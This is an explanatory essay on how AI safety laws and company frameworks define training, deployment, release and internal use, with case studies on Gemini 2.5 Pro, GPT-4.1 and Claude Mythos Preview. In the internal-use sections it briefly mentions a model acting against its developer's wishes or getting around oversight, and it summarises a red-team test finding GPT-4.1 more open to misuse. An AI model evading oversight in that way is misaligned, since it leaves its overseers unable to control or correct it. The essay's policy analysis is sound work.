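# Unclear Definitions in AI Safety Rules: Release, Training, Use and How to Draft for Hard Cases

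## Why do AI safety rules turn on a few words, and why are those words unclear at the edges?

AI safety rules are the laws, official guidelines and company policies that oblige developers of AI models to test them, publish documents about them, report accidents or hold a model back. Nearly all of these rules apply only when a defined word does, such as when someone has "trained" a model above a certain size, "deployed" one, or "modified" one that another company made. It is usually clear whether the word fits, but cases that lawyers could argue either way are common because a model is a file that other people can copy, alter, imitate and resell.

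Suppose a company downloads a language model that its maker has published for anyone to use, trains it further on a few thousand legal contracts, and sells law firms access to the result through a website. Has the company trained a model, released one, or only used one?

In the European Union, the answer depends partly on how much compute the company used to modify the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test, under which a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Compute is measured in operations, or FLOP, which many laws use as a stand-in for how capable a model is likely to be. Suppose the maker used 3 × 10^24 operations for the original training. Training on the contracts might add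 2 × 10^19. The threshold would then be 10^24, about fifty thousand times what the company used. So the company probably has no duties as the provider of a model, though it may well have some as the provider of the product it built around the model.

California's law on the largest models, SB 53, covers only those trained with more than 10^26 operations, so on these figures it doesn't apply to the company. If the downloaded model had instead taken 2 × 10^26 operations to train, the answer would be less clear. The statute, which the document archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the original training run plus any fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This could mean that a company that slightly fine-tunes another firm's model now has a model of its own above the threshold. But "the developer" could also mean a single party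 responsible for both runs, which would exclude the company. The definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power "the person has used", which favours the second reading but doesn't quite settle the matter.

The wording of an AI safety rule matters because it sets both the trigger (the facts that make the rule apply) and the duty (what someone must then do). SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report on a model's intended uses and restrictions. The duty applies only if the training exceeds 10^26 operations, the company counts as the model's developer, and it makes a new or substantially modified version available to outsiders. A company that doesn't meet all three conditions owes no report, whatever the model can do. The penalty has its own trigger. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, California's attorney general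 can sue a "large" frontier developer, meaning one with over $500 million in annual revenue. That clause doesn't cover a smaller developer that owes a report but never publishes it.

### From pre-training to wrapper

In the first stage, pre-training, the developer feeds a neural network an enormous amount of text, images or other data and adjusts the network's numerical parameters, called weights, until it predicts the data well. This stage builds the model's general abilities and has usually taken most of the compute.

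Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually with far less compute than the original training. Developers do it to make a model follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Customers do it to adapt a model to their line of work, and some people do it to remove the refusals.

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The student can gain much of the teacher's ability with a small fraction of the compute used to train the teacher, which is a problem for any rule based on training compute.

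A developer who releases a model by publishing its weights lets anyone run and alter it on their own machines, and can't take it back. If the developer instead offers an API, an interface for sending prompts and receiving answers, it keeps the weights and can cut off a customer's access. A wrapper is a product built on another company's model, usually through an API. For example, a tutoring app might have its own screen and standing instructions but pass every question to a model that somebody else runs.

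Real models don't move through these steps in a fixed order. The European Commission acknowledges that distillation, merging weights and similar techniques make it hard to say where one model stops and another starts, so it reads "model" broadly. It treats a model's life as beginning with the large pre-training run, and counts anything the same provider does to it later as part of the same model. When somebody else modifies the model, the Commission considers separately whether the result is a new one. The same fine-tuning can therefore create a legally new model or not, depending on who did it. That can be unclear when a customer fine-tunes through an API, because the customer picks the data but the developer holds the weights. The Commission would decide such cases one by one, and suggests that control of the weights may matter a lot.

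### Model and system

The contract company sells a website, which includes more than a set of weights. Regulators tend to call the whole product an AI system and the trained part inside it a model. The EU's AI Act makes this distinction in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before its articles. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, models are components of systems, and a model needs something more, such as a user interface, to become a system. The Act sets separate lists of duties for model providers and system providers.

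American drafters have blurred the distinction between a model and a system. California's SB 53 and New York's law (New York State Senate, *Section 1420 Definitions*, 2026) both define an "artificial intelligence model" as a kind of "machine-based system". The rest of the definition, which covers autonomy, outputs that influence "physical or virtual environments", and inference from inputs, closely follows the EU's definition of an AI *system* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 3*). Read literally, these definitions could make the contract company's website a model under California law and a system under EU law.

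Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, found no settled usage of either term. They screened 896 academic papers, manually reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and counted 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term and 43 of a model. Most of the official definitions derive from texts by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and Sun and colleagues think the OECD's revisions made the confusion worse. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture, while a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

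The line between a model and a system matters outside standards committees, and the best evidence Sun and colleagues give is a Chinese prosecution. A court convicted the developers of an app called AlienChat of producing obscene material. It put the fault on them and not on the underlying model because it found that components of the system had drawn the behaviour out, so the distinction helped to decide who was guilty. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train the model behind it, then allowed it back once OpenAI had added disclosures. That remedy changed the service, but the data may have stayed embedded in the model. Sun and colleagues also cite the facial recognition company Clearview AI, which argued that its algorithm was separate from its database of faces, but they grant that differences in privacy law were the main factor in that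 dispute.

### The laws and the company policies

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems by the risk they pose, from banned practices down to uses it does not regulate. Since August 2025 it has also put duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. "Placing on the market" triggers these duties. Providers of the most capable models, those "with systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this class once its training passes 10^25 operations. Enforcement of the model rules began on 2 August 2026, and the last rules for high-risk systems will not apply until August 2028, after amendments passed in 2026, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission's guidelines show how it means to enforce the Act, but they are not binding, since only the EU's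 Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. SB 1047 would have required developers to have safety protocols and a shutdown capability in place before training began. SB 53 dropped that requirement, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts, and concentrates on deployment, so much more depends on the meaning of "deploy" than would have under SB 1047. Frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

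New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature passed a rather different text in 2025, and the governor then negotiated a replacement and signed it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The definitions now match California's almost word for word. Gluck lists what still differs: developers have 72 hours to report an incident, fines for repeat violations reach $3 million against California's $1 million, and the regulator can make its own rules. The 2025 text expressly covered some distilled models, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, but the new definition of a frontier model doesn't mention them.

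A frontier safety framework is a developer's own policy. It names the dangerous abilities the developer will test for, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and sets thresholds at which the developer will add safeguards. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon had equivalents. These frameworks were voluntary, but both state laws now oblige large developers to have one, publish it and comply with it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also subjects developers to fines for failing to comply with their own frameworks. Each company therefore writes some of the conditions that trigger its own legal duties, and can choose how precisely to word them.

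### Ambiguity, vagueness and open texture

Philosophers of language distinguish several kinds of unclearness that people usually treat as one, and each kind needs a different fix.

A word is ambiguous when it has two distinct meanings and the reader must pick one. "Release" can mean publishing a model's weights or opening a paid API to it. A company that promises to run certain tests "before release" could mean before either event, and a drafter can remove the ambiguity by specifying which.

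A term is vague when it has a single meaning with no sharp boundary. SB 53 requires a new report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified" version of a model. If a hundred fine-tuning runs were ranked from smallest to largest, nobody could point to the one where "substantially" begins. The law also requires frameworks to cover decisions to use a model "extensively internally", which is equally vague. A numerical threshold would remove the vagueness but would have drawbacks.

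Open texture is a harder problem. The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term in "Verifiability" (1945). Suppose a substance passes all of chemists' tests for gold but then gives off a kind of radiation nobody has seen before. Past use of the word "gold" doesn't settle whether the substance is gold, even though the word had never seemed vague. Waismann thought that more accurate rules could cure vagueness but never open texture, because nobody can list in advance everything that might raise a doubt.

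H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into the theory of law. In "Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals" (1958), Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it's unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart said that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of debatable cases around it. *The Concept of Law* (1961) explains that lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, so they haven't fully settled their aims either. The people who banned vehicles wanted peace and quiet, but hadn't considered how much of it they would give up to let a child use an electric toy car. When that case arises, a judge has to make that choice.

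Lon Fuller, replying to Hart in the same year, doubted that words alone could settle even the core cases. He imagined veterans who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it's far from obvious that the ban covers it. Fuller argued that a reader can't tell which cases are clear without first asking what the rule is for. This disagreement matters for AI rules because a developer's lawyer will usually want to rely on the wording alone, while a regulator will usually want to start from the purpose.

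The history of AI law includes a case of open texture. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted systems by risk, largely according to what people would use them for. General-purpose models have no single use to sort them by, so the Council and the Parliament added a chapter for them. In a smaller, hypothetical case, a developer takes two published models, each trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, and averages their weights in an afternoon with almost no compute. It is unclear whether anyone has trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. California's definition refers to "the original training run", in the singular. The drafters seem to have pictured one run with later additions, but the merged model comes from two.

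### Rules, standards and the price of a number

Replacing vague words with numbers is not always worth the effort. The usual starting point on this question is "Rules Versus Standards" (1992), in which Louis Kaplow, an economist and lawyer, distinguishes the two by when they get their content. A rule gets its content before people act, as with a ban on driving above 55 miles an hour. A standard gets much of its content afterwards, when a court decides what counted as "excessive speed". A rule takes more work to write because someone has to choose the right number in advance, while a standard takes more work each time a driver has to guess or a judge has to decide. Rules therefore work better where the same situation comes up constantly, and standards where cases are rare and unlike one another.

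Frontier AI fits this scheme awkwardly. There are few developers and their cases differ a great deal, which on Kaplow's reasoning favours standards. But developers plan training runs months ahead and need to know whether a rule will cover them, and a judgement made after dangerous weights have been published does little good. California has leaned towards numerical definitions. SB 53 requires a state department to review the definitions every year and consider whether developers can tell before training that the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A definition based on a word like "dangerous" would have difficulty meeting all three criteria.

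A numerical threshold gives certainty but often fits the rule's purpose badly. A rule is over-inclusive when it catches cases that don't matter for its purpose and under-inclusive when it misses cases that do. Compute thresholds can be both. In *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, notes that training compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and that definitions built from stacked proxies easily drift from their purpose. The main worry is under-inclusion, as better algorithms produce highly capable models below the threshold. The Commission's guidelines give an example of over-inclusion. Their numerical test for a general-purpose model is 10^23 operations and the ability to generate language, images or video. A model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech passes this test, although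 it does just one thing. The Commission therefore treats its number as indicative and includes or excludes exceptional models according to what they can do. Backing the rule with a standard in this way gives up some of the certainty that made the number attractive.

Two drafts of California's SB 1047 show how a few words can change a rule from covering too much to covering too little. The May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* enough compute for similar performance, which would have included efficient newcomers. The final version covered models above 10^26 operations *and* above $100 million in training cost. As computing gets cheaper, the cost condition would exempt more and more models that exceed the compute threshold. Kaplow didn't think rules had to fit their purpose badly, because a sufficiently complicated rule could follow its purpose as closely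 as a standard does. Drafters keep rules simple because complicated ones take more work to write and learn.

### Reading a rule to get out of it

So far, the contract company has been an honest reader that wants to know its obligations. Other readers want to avoid having any. In "The Path of the Law" (1897), Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge in Massachusetts, advised anyone who wants to know only what the law is to look at it as a "bad man" does, caring only about the consequences he can predict. Holmes meant this as a way to keep law separate from morals, but a drafter can also use it to test a sentence by asking how the bad man would interpret it.

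Adversarial reading is the search for an interpretation that fits a rule's words but defeats its purpose. For example, someone trying to avoid the Commission's one-third test could stop fine-tuning at 33 per cent of the original model's training compute. They could also have two companies use a quarter each, one after the other, so that the regulator would have to argue that the two modifications were one.

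"The Elusive Spirit of the Law" (1991), by Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan, describes how professional advisers got around a definition in British company accounting law. The law required a group of companies to show its subsidiaries' debts on its own balance sheet, and defined a subsidiary largely by shareholding and by control over the make-up of the board. Advisers therefore designed companies that the parent controlled in practice but that fell just outside the definition, which kept those companies' debts off the group's balance sheet. McBarnet and Whelan called this creative compliance. It wasn't fraud, and the people doing it could truthfully claim to have followed the law. Precise definitions helped them because they could work out exactly what would fall outside the rule. McBarnet and Whelan weren't confident that broad principles would do much better, because businesses press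 for guidance on what a principle means and that guidance becomes a new set of rules.

How far this applies to AI is uncertain. Accounting had a mature industry of advisers and decades of practice, and a regulator with only a handful of frontier developers to watch can watch each of them closely. But outsiders can inspect a shareholding much more easily than a training run. California's drafters seem to have anticipated the subsidiary trick in one place. A developer's revenue includes that of its affiliates, and "affiliate" is defined by direct or indirect control. They were less careful with "deploy", which requires making a model available to a "third party". The act's list of definitions omits that phrase, so a developer that gives its model to a sister company could argue that it hasn't deployed it.

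## When has a model been released?

California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act both tie duties to the moment a model reaches outsiders, but they define that moment differently. Under SB 53, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, a developer "deploys" a frontier model by making it available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", whether or not anyone pays. The definition excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model".

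The transparency report is due by deployment. According to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), it can be a system card or model card, a document in which a developer describes a model and usually its safety tests.

The trigger in EU law is "placing on the market", which means making a model available on the EU market for the first time. The model must be supplied as part of a commercial activity, but it can be free. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines give nine examples, including an API, a public download, a chatbot on a website and a copy installed on a customer's own machines. Eight describe ways a model reaches outsiders, and the ninth covers some models that a company uses only internally. None sets a minimum number of users.

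California's definition has no territorial limit and doesn't require commercial activity. Unlike the EU's, it also has an explicit exception for evaluators. The nearest European equivalent is in the definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. That exclusion ends once a model is on the market, so a developer can't use it to prove that a model hasn't reached the market.

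### Publishing weights and running a service

Both laws treat publishing a model's weights and selling access through an API as the same kind of event. The machine-learning researcher Jeremy Howard had argued against this. In *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024), he complained that SB 1047, the stricter bill that California's governor later vetoed, used both "deploy" and "release" without defining either.

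Howard proposed using "release" only for handing over weights and code, and "deployment" for running a system that uses them, such as ChatGPT or an API. He argued that weights are only a list of numbers and can't hurt anyone until somebody connects them to inputs and outputs. Lawmakers could therefore protect open-source developers by regulating deployment, including deployment inside a company, but not release. A law regulating release would burden those developers but hardly affect companies such as OpenAI, which mostly deployed models without publishing the weights.

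Howard is right that weights do nothing by themselves. But Howard also points out that anyone can copy published weights, and that a few hours of fine-tuning can completely change how a model behaves. Both of these points are reasons to regulate release. Once the weights are public, the people deploying them may be anonymous or abroad, so a regulator's last chance to deal with one identifiable company is before publication.

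The distinction between offering a model through an API and publishing its weights is still useful, because only publishing the weights is irreversible. SB 53 does not make this distinction. "Use" covers the API, "copying" and "modification" cover the weights, and the developer owes the same report in either case.

In "The Gradient of Generative AI Release" (2023), Irene Solaiman, then at the AI company Hugging Face, had already described six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, through a cloud service or API, downloadable, and fully open. More open release gives the developer less control over misuse but makes the model easier for outsiders to study. Solaiman had worked on OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, in which the company published four versions of increasing size between February and November 2019. Anyone who writes a rule with a single trigger has to pick a point on this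 gradient. California's drafters picked one near the closed end, since giving a single outsider access is enough to trigger the rule unless the exception applies.

### Hard cases

The table gives the most likely reading of each law for five kinds of access. The Commission insists on case-by-case assessment, and its examples don't mention previews, waiting lists or evaluators, so some of the European answers are inferences.

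| Kind of access | California: "deploy" | EU: "placing on the market" |
|---|---|---|
| Preview for people on a waiting list | Yes, unless the developer mainly wants their help in developing or evaluating the model | Yes, once the first customer in the Union gets access |
| Free "experimental" version open to everyone | Yes, though a developer could try to use the exception | Yes, if people in the Union can use it |
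| Paid access for selected partners | Yes, if they use the model for their own work | Yes, if a partner receives it in the Union or sells a product containing it there |
| Test by outside evaluators | No | Probably not |
| Staged rollout | Yes, at the first stage that isn't mainly a test | Yes, at the first commercial stage that reaches the Union |

A waiting list by itself makes little difference to whether a model has been released. Under California law, people given access from the list are third parties, and the European Commission considers a model to be on the market once its developer has supplied it to a single downstream company in the EU.

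In the EU, whether giving evaluators a model counts as placing it on the market depends largely on the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product law. Readers are instructed to follow it in the guidelines. Under the Blue Guide, a manufacturer that hands over pre-production units for testing hasn't yet placed them on the market. But the handbook deals mainly with physical products, and it's debatable when a model that its developer keeps updating stops being pre-production.

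A developer's model can also be placed on the Union market without the developer dealing with anyone there. Suppose the developer supplies a model to an American company, which builds it into a product and sells that product in Europe. The Commission would treat the model as placed on the Union market and the original developer as its provider. The developer can prevent this by clearly and unequivocally excluding the Union. The American company then becomes the provider.

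In a staged rollout, it can be hard to tell which stage counts as the release. A developer might give a model to 50 contracted testers, then to 5,000 volunteers, then to everyone. Under California's SB 53, the developer's report is due at the first stage whose primary purpose is something other than development or evaluation. Giving the model to the contracted testers clearly doesn't trigger the report and giving it to the public clearly does, but the volunteer stage is ambiguous. Most companies would want the volunteers both to report bugs, which is evaluation, and to get used to the product and recommend it, which is marketing. SB 53 gives no method for deciding which purpose is primary.

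The statute also doesn't specify whose purpose counts. It most naturally means the developer's, because the developer makes the model available. That reading favors the developer, which writes the announcement, the contract and the internal memo explaining why it gave people access. But the words could also cover a customer's purpose. A bank that takes a free one-month trial to decide whether to buy a model is evaluating it. If that were enough, a company could offer free trials to thousands of businesses without the model counting as deployed.

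A court would probably reject that reading, because the exception would then cover most of what the rule is meant to govern. It could look beyond the stated purpose to what users were allowed to do, whether they paid, and whether the developer collected and used their results. But none of these factors is in the definition, so a developer can't be sure in advance how much weight a court would give each one.

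### Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-documented dispute about what counts as deployment began on 25 March 2025, when Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro publicly available as an "experimental" model without a safety report. SB 53 hadn't become law and the EU's duties for model providers hadn't started, so the dispute was about voluntary promises. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) describes two. At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish reports on major public releases that were more powerful than the existing state of the art. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it promised to be transparent about its safety evaluations and about any role governments and other outsiders played in assessing risks.

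On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, explained the missing report to TechCrunch. According to TIME's later summary, Doshi said that an experimental rollout put a model out in a limited way to collect feedback and improve it before the production launch. Doshi also said that Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card at that launch. But a few days before the interview, Google had opened the model to all of its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions, and announced on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

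A short model card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. On 28 April Google added details of specific evaluations, which had found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) put off the full technical report until the 2.5 series was "generally available". Meanwhile, Google's *Start building with Gemini 2.5 Pro* announced that developers could pay for a "public preview" with higher usage limits while the free experimental version stayed online. According to Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025), a longer report came out in late June.

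On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians to the head of Google DeepMind. The letter, which now has 63 signatories, accuses the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. It rejects the "experimental" label as an excuse and calls for a definition that matches ordinary usage: "when a model is publicly accessible, it is deployed." Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

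Google also told TIME that the institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after 25 March. The Seoul commitments included testing "before deploying", with independent evaluators taking part "as appropriate". The institute got the model too late to test it before deployment if the experimental version counted as a deployment, but it may have been on time if deployment came only with the production launch.

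The lawmakers' definition fits ordinary usage and would settle the Gemini case. But it is narrower than California's because it excludes waiting-list previews and models offered only to selected partners, neither of which is publicly accessible. It also wouldn't have set a date for the safety report. The passages the letter quotes from the Seoul commitments contain no deadline for publication, which helps explain why the letter separately demands a timetable. Google's claim to have kept its word was therefore more defensible than it may sound, at least as a reading of the text.

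If SB 53 had been in force and Gemini 2.5 Pro had exceeded the law's compute threshold, Google would have owed a report by 25 March unless the exception applied. Doshi's explanation comes close to the wording of that exception, since collecting feedback to improve a model is a way of developing it. That argument would have been defensible for a small trial, but it looks weak for a service open to hundreds of millions of people, especially after Google had publicly given a different reason for opening it.

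### GPT-4.1

A developer can admit that it has released a model and still avoid a reporting duty by disputing another word. OpenAI did this in April 2025 when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. Nolan reports that OpenAI justified this by saying GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", because OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3, beat it on many benchmarks.

OpenAI's policies gave this some support. In CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, a spokesperson pointed to the company's framework, which focuses on deployments with a "plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" that existing safeguards don't address. The spokesperson also cited a 2023 post in which OpenAI said it would prioritise safety testing for models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Under that test, a company can release any number of models without a report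 as long as each is weaker than the best one available.

SplxAI, a company that sells security testing, ran more than 1,000 simulated tests on a financial-advice chatbot built on GPT-4.1. It found GPT-4.1 three times as likely as its predecessor, GPT-4o, to go off-topic and allow intentional misuse. This doesn't show that OpenAI misapplied its framework, which is about severe harms. The comparison also wasn't entirely fair to GPT-4.1, because SplxAI reused prompts written for GPT-4o and got better results after several hours of rewriting them.

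But Dominik Jurinčić, one of the researchers, pointed out that OpenAI had marketed GPT-4.1 as a kind of successor to its most popular model for businesses, so many companies were likely to switch to it whether or not it counted as a frontier model. They would have wanted to know how its behaviour differed.

OpenAI's argument wouldn't work under SB 53, whose compute threshold doesn't depend on whether a better model exists. Outsiders would still have had trouble applying that threshold to GPT-4.1, because OpenAI didn't publish the model's training compute.

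### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to offer it to the public and instead set up a programme for selected organisations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names Apple, Google, Microsoft and Cisco among the launch partners, and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

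People disagreed about whether this was a release. The programmer Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that Anthropic "didn't release" the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) uses the word both ways, explaining the decision "not to release" Mythos for general availability and, a few pages later, the decision to "release the model to a small number of partners". It also describes "deploying" an early version within the company, which wouldn't count as deployment under California law.

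If Mythos exceeds the compute threshold, Anthropic probably deployed it in SB 53's sense. The phrase "gated research preview" on the Glasswing page suggests the exception for development and evaluation, but most of the other facts don't. The partners were using the model for their own "defensive security work". The listed price was $25 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) and $125 per million output tokens, although Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic separately gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations, to assess its risks, and their access fits the exception far better.

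Journalists described the programme's purpose differently. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) called Glasswing an initiative to let organisations "test Mythos capabilities before it's released more widely". Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, included Cisco among the early "testers". Anthropic had deployed the model if the programme's main purpose was to secure the partners' software, but not if it was to test the model. A company that wanted to avoid the duty would say the purpose was testing, and that would probably be partly true.

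This made little practical difference, because Anthropic published a system card of more than 240 pages on the day of the announcement. A more secretive company with the same partners could have tried to rely on the exception.

In Europe the main difficulty was geography. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported that the preview went mainly to American companies. The Commission spent weeks asking for access. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, avoided saying whether the service was offered in Europe. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns* quotes him on risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe".

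The law firm CMS was unsure whether the EU had any authority over the model at that stage. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* suggests that Anthropic could, if necessary, rely on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. That seems doubtful when partners were paying to use the model on their own software. CMS acknowledges that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions but thinks Glasswing probably didn't involve such testing, even though the model was finding flaws in software already in use.

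Anthropic would have a better argument if nobody in the Union had access, because it would then have supplied nothing on the Union market. But several launch partners have large European operations, and it is unclear from the announcement whether their staff there could use Mythos. Two other partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products internationally. If either had built Mythos into a product for European customers, the model would have been on the Union market under the Commission's guidelines. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may apply even to models that a company never releases publicly.

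The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, then became a hard case. Bloomberg Law reported on 1 June that Anthropic would let ENISA join Glasswing. By 19 June, Constantin reported, ENISA had missed out on access after a US export order shut down other versions of Mythos, while some early users of the preview kept theirs. In September ENISA obtained a later version, Mythos 5, and began testing it, according to *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

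If ENISA only tests Mythos, it is acting as an evaluator, and supplying the model to a public agency for testing is arguably not a commercial activity. If ENISA also uses Mythos to find flaws in European systems, it is doing what the American partners do, and would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary customer in the Union.

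## Do the rules apply to a model used only by its developer?

Suppose a developer trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and keeps it in-house, where engineers use it to write code, run experiments and help design the next model. Under California's SB 53, the developer hasn't deployed the model, because no third party has access to it, so the developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report. If the developer later sells a weaker model, it will have to publish a report on that model but still not on the first one.

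Developers keep some models to themselves for long periods. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that a model can be riskier in-house than after release. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may let them read private code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. Customers, outside researchers and journalists also aren't there to notice when something goes wrong.

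On the other hand, the users of an in-house model are employees the company can identify. Misuse by strangers, a large part of what release rules are meant to prevent, is therefore much less of a problem. The main worries are that the model will act against its developer's wishes, that an employee will abuse it, and that the company will use it to speed up its research without anyone outside knowing.

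Kwon and Casper compared the EU's AI Act, the two state laws and a federal bill from 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, and found three gaps. One is scope, since it is often unclear whether internal use triggers any duties. The federal bill would require developers of advanced systems to provide code, training data and weights on request. But its main prohibition is on deploying a system without complying, and it defines "deploy" as giving access outside the developer's custody, so the prohibition wouldn't apply to a model used only inside the company.

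Timing creates another gap, because most rules call for an assessment at a fixed point, such as a launch, but an in-house model may never be launched and may change every day. Kwon and Casper imagine a developer that assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be far more capable, yet no new disclosure is due if the developer considers each change immaterial. Both state laws let developers write their own criteria for which changes are material.

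The remaining gap is regulators' access to information. To show that a law applies to a model, regulators need to know how much compute the model took and what the company does with it, but they often can't demand those facts until the law applies. New York requires large developers to register, so the state learns who they are but not what models they are running.

Better definitions could close the gap in scope and narrow the gap in timing. They would do little about the gap in information, because closing it depends on inspections or on employees willing to report risks. SB 53 protects some employees who do so, but Kwon and Casper found no equivalent in New York's law.

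### Internal use in California and New York

Both state laws have separate provisions on internal use, which cover some of what "deploy" leaves out. A large developer's published safety framework must describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally".

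The undefined word "extensively" may be a smaller problem than Kwon and Casper suggest. They treat it as a critical ambiguity because it leaves the line between development and regulated use unclear. But in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the word qualifies only the review before a decision, not the duty to describe how the company manages internal-use risk.

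The law also requires a developer to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another agreed schedule. According to Kwon and Casper, California requires these quarterly summaries too. A developer could try to avoid this duty by saying that it made no assessment that quarter and so has nothing to summarise. That would be risky, because both laws require it to follow its own framework, which must explain how it assesses this risk.

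The New York text doesn't define "internal use" either, and this gap is more awkward because it is unclear whether testing a model counts as using it. The summaries should cover dangerous tests if testing counts. Otherwise, a company could leave out a long-running internal project by calling it an evaluation. The summaries are confidential in any case, so the public would learn about an in-house model only if the developer chose to publish something.

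The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July 2026, drops the vague word "extensively". A large developer would have to explain in its framework how it decides "whether to internally utilize such model", and the largest developers would also have to hire licensed outside assessors whose work covers internal use. However, "utilize" arguably covers even a single engineer trying out a new model for an afternoon.

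### The EU's research exemption

The EU AI Act's rules on scope don't explicitly mention internal use. They exempt research, testing and development done before anyone places a model on the market or puts a system into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. A separate exclusion covers AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research.

Pistillo, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, says it is an open question whether the Act applies to internal use, but makes a good argument that it does. "Putting into service" includes supplying an AI system "for own use in the Union". So a developer that gives its staff a working system has put it into service, and the exemption for earlier research and testing no longer applies. The exclusion for scientific research wouldn't cover a company that uses the system to build commercial products, because science would not be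 the system's sole purpose.

This phrase applies to systems, but the duties that matter most for frontier developers apply to models, which the Act covers only when somebody places them on the market. Recital 97 partly addresses this by treating a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper think this would cover most models that do real work inside a company, because staff need tools and an interface to use them.

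But the same recital leaves out models used for purely internal processes if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines follow this test. A developer could claim that its in-house coding model isn't essential because its engineers could write the code themselves. That claim gets weaker as the model does more of the work, though neither the recital nor the guidelines set a numerical threshold.

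The other difficulty is geographic, since it is hard to say that a company has put a system into service "in the Union" if only its staff in San Francisco use it. Pistillo considers other ways the Act could apply, including when people in the Union use a system's output. A regulator could try that argument if an in-house model wrote much of the code for a product on sale in Europe, but this would stretch the word "output".

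### The escapes of 2026

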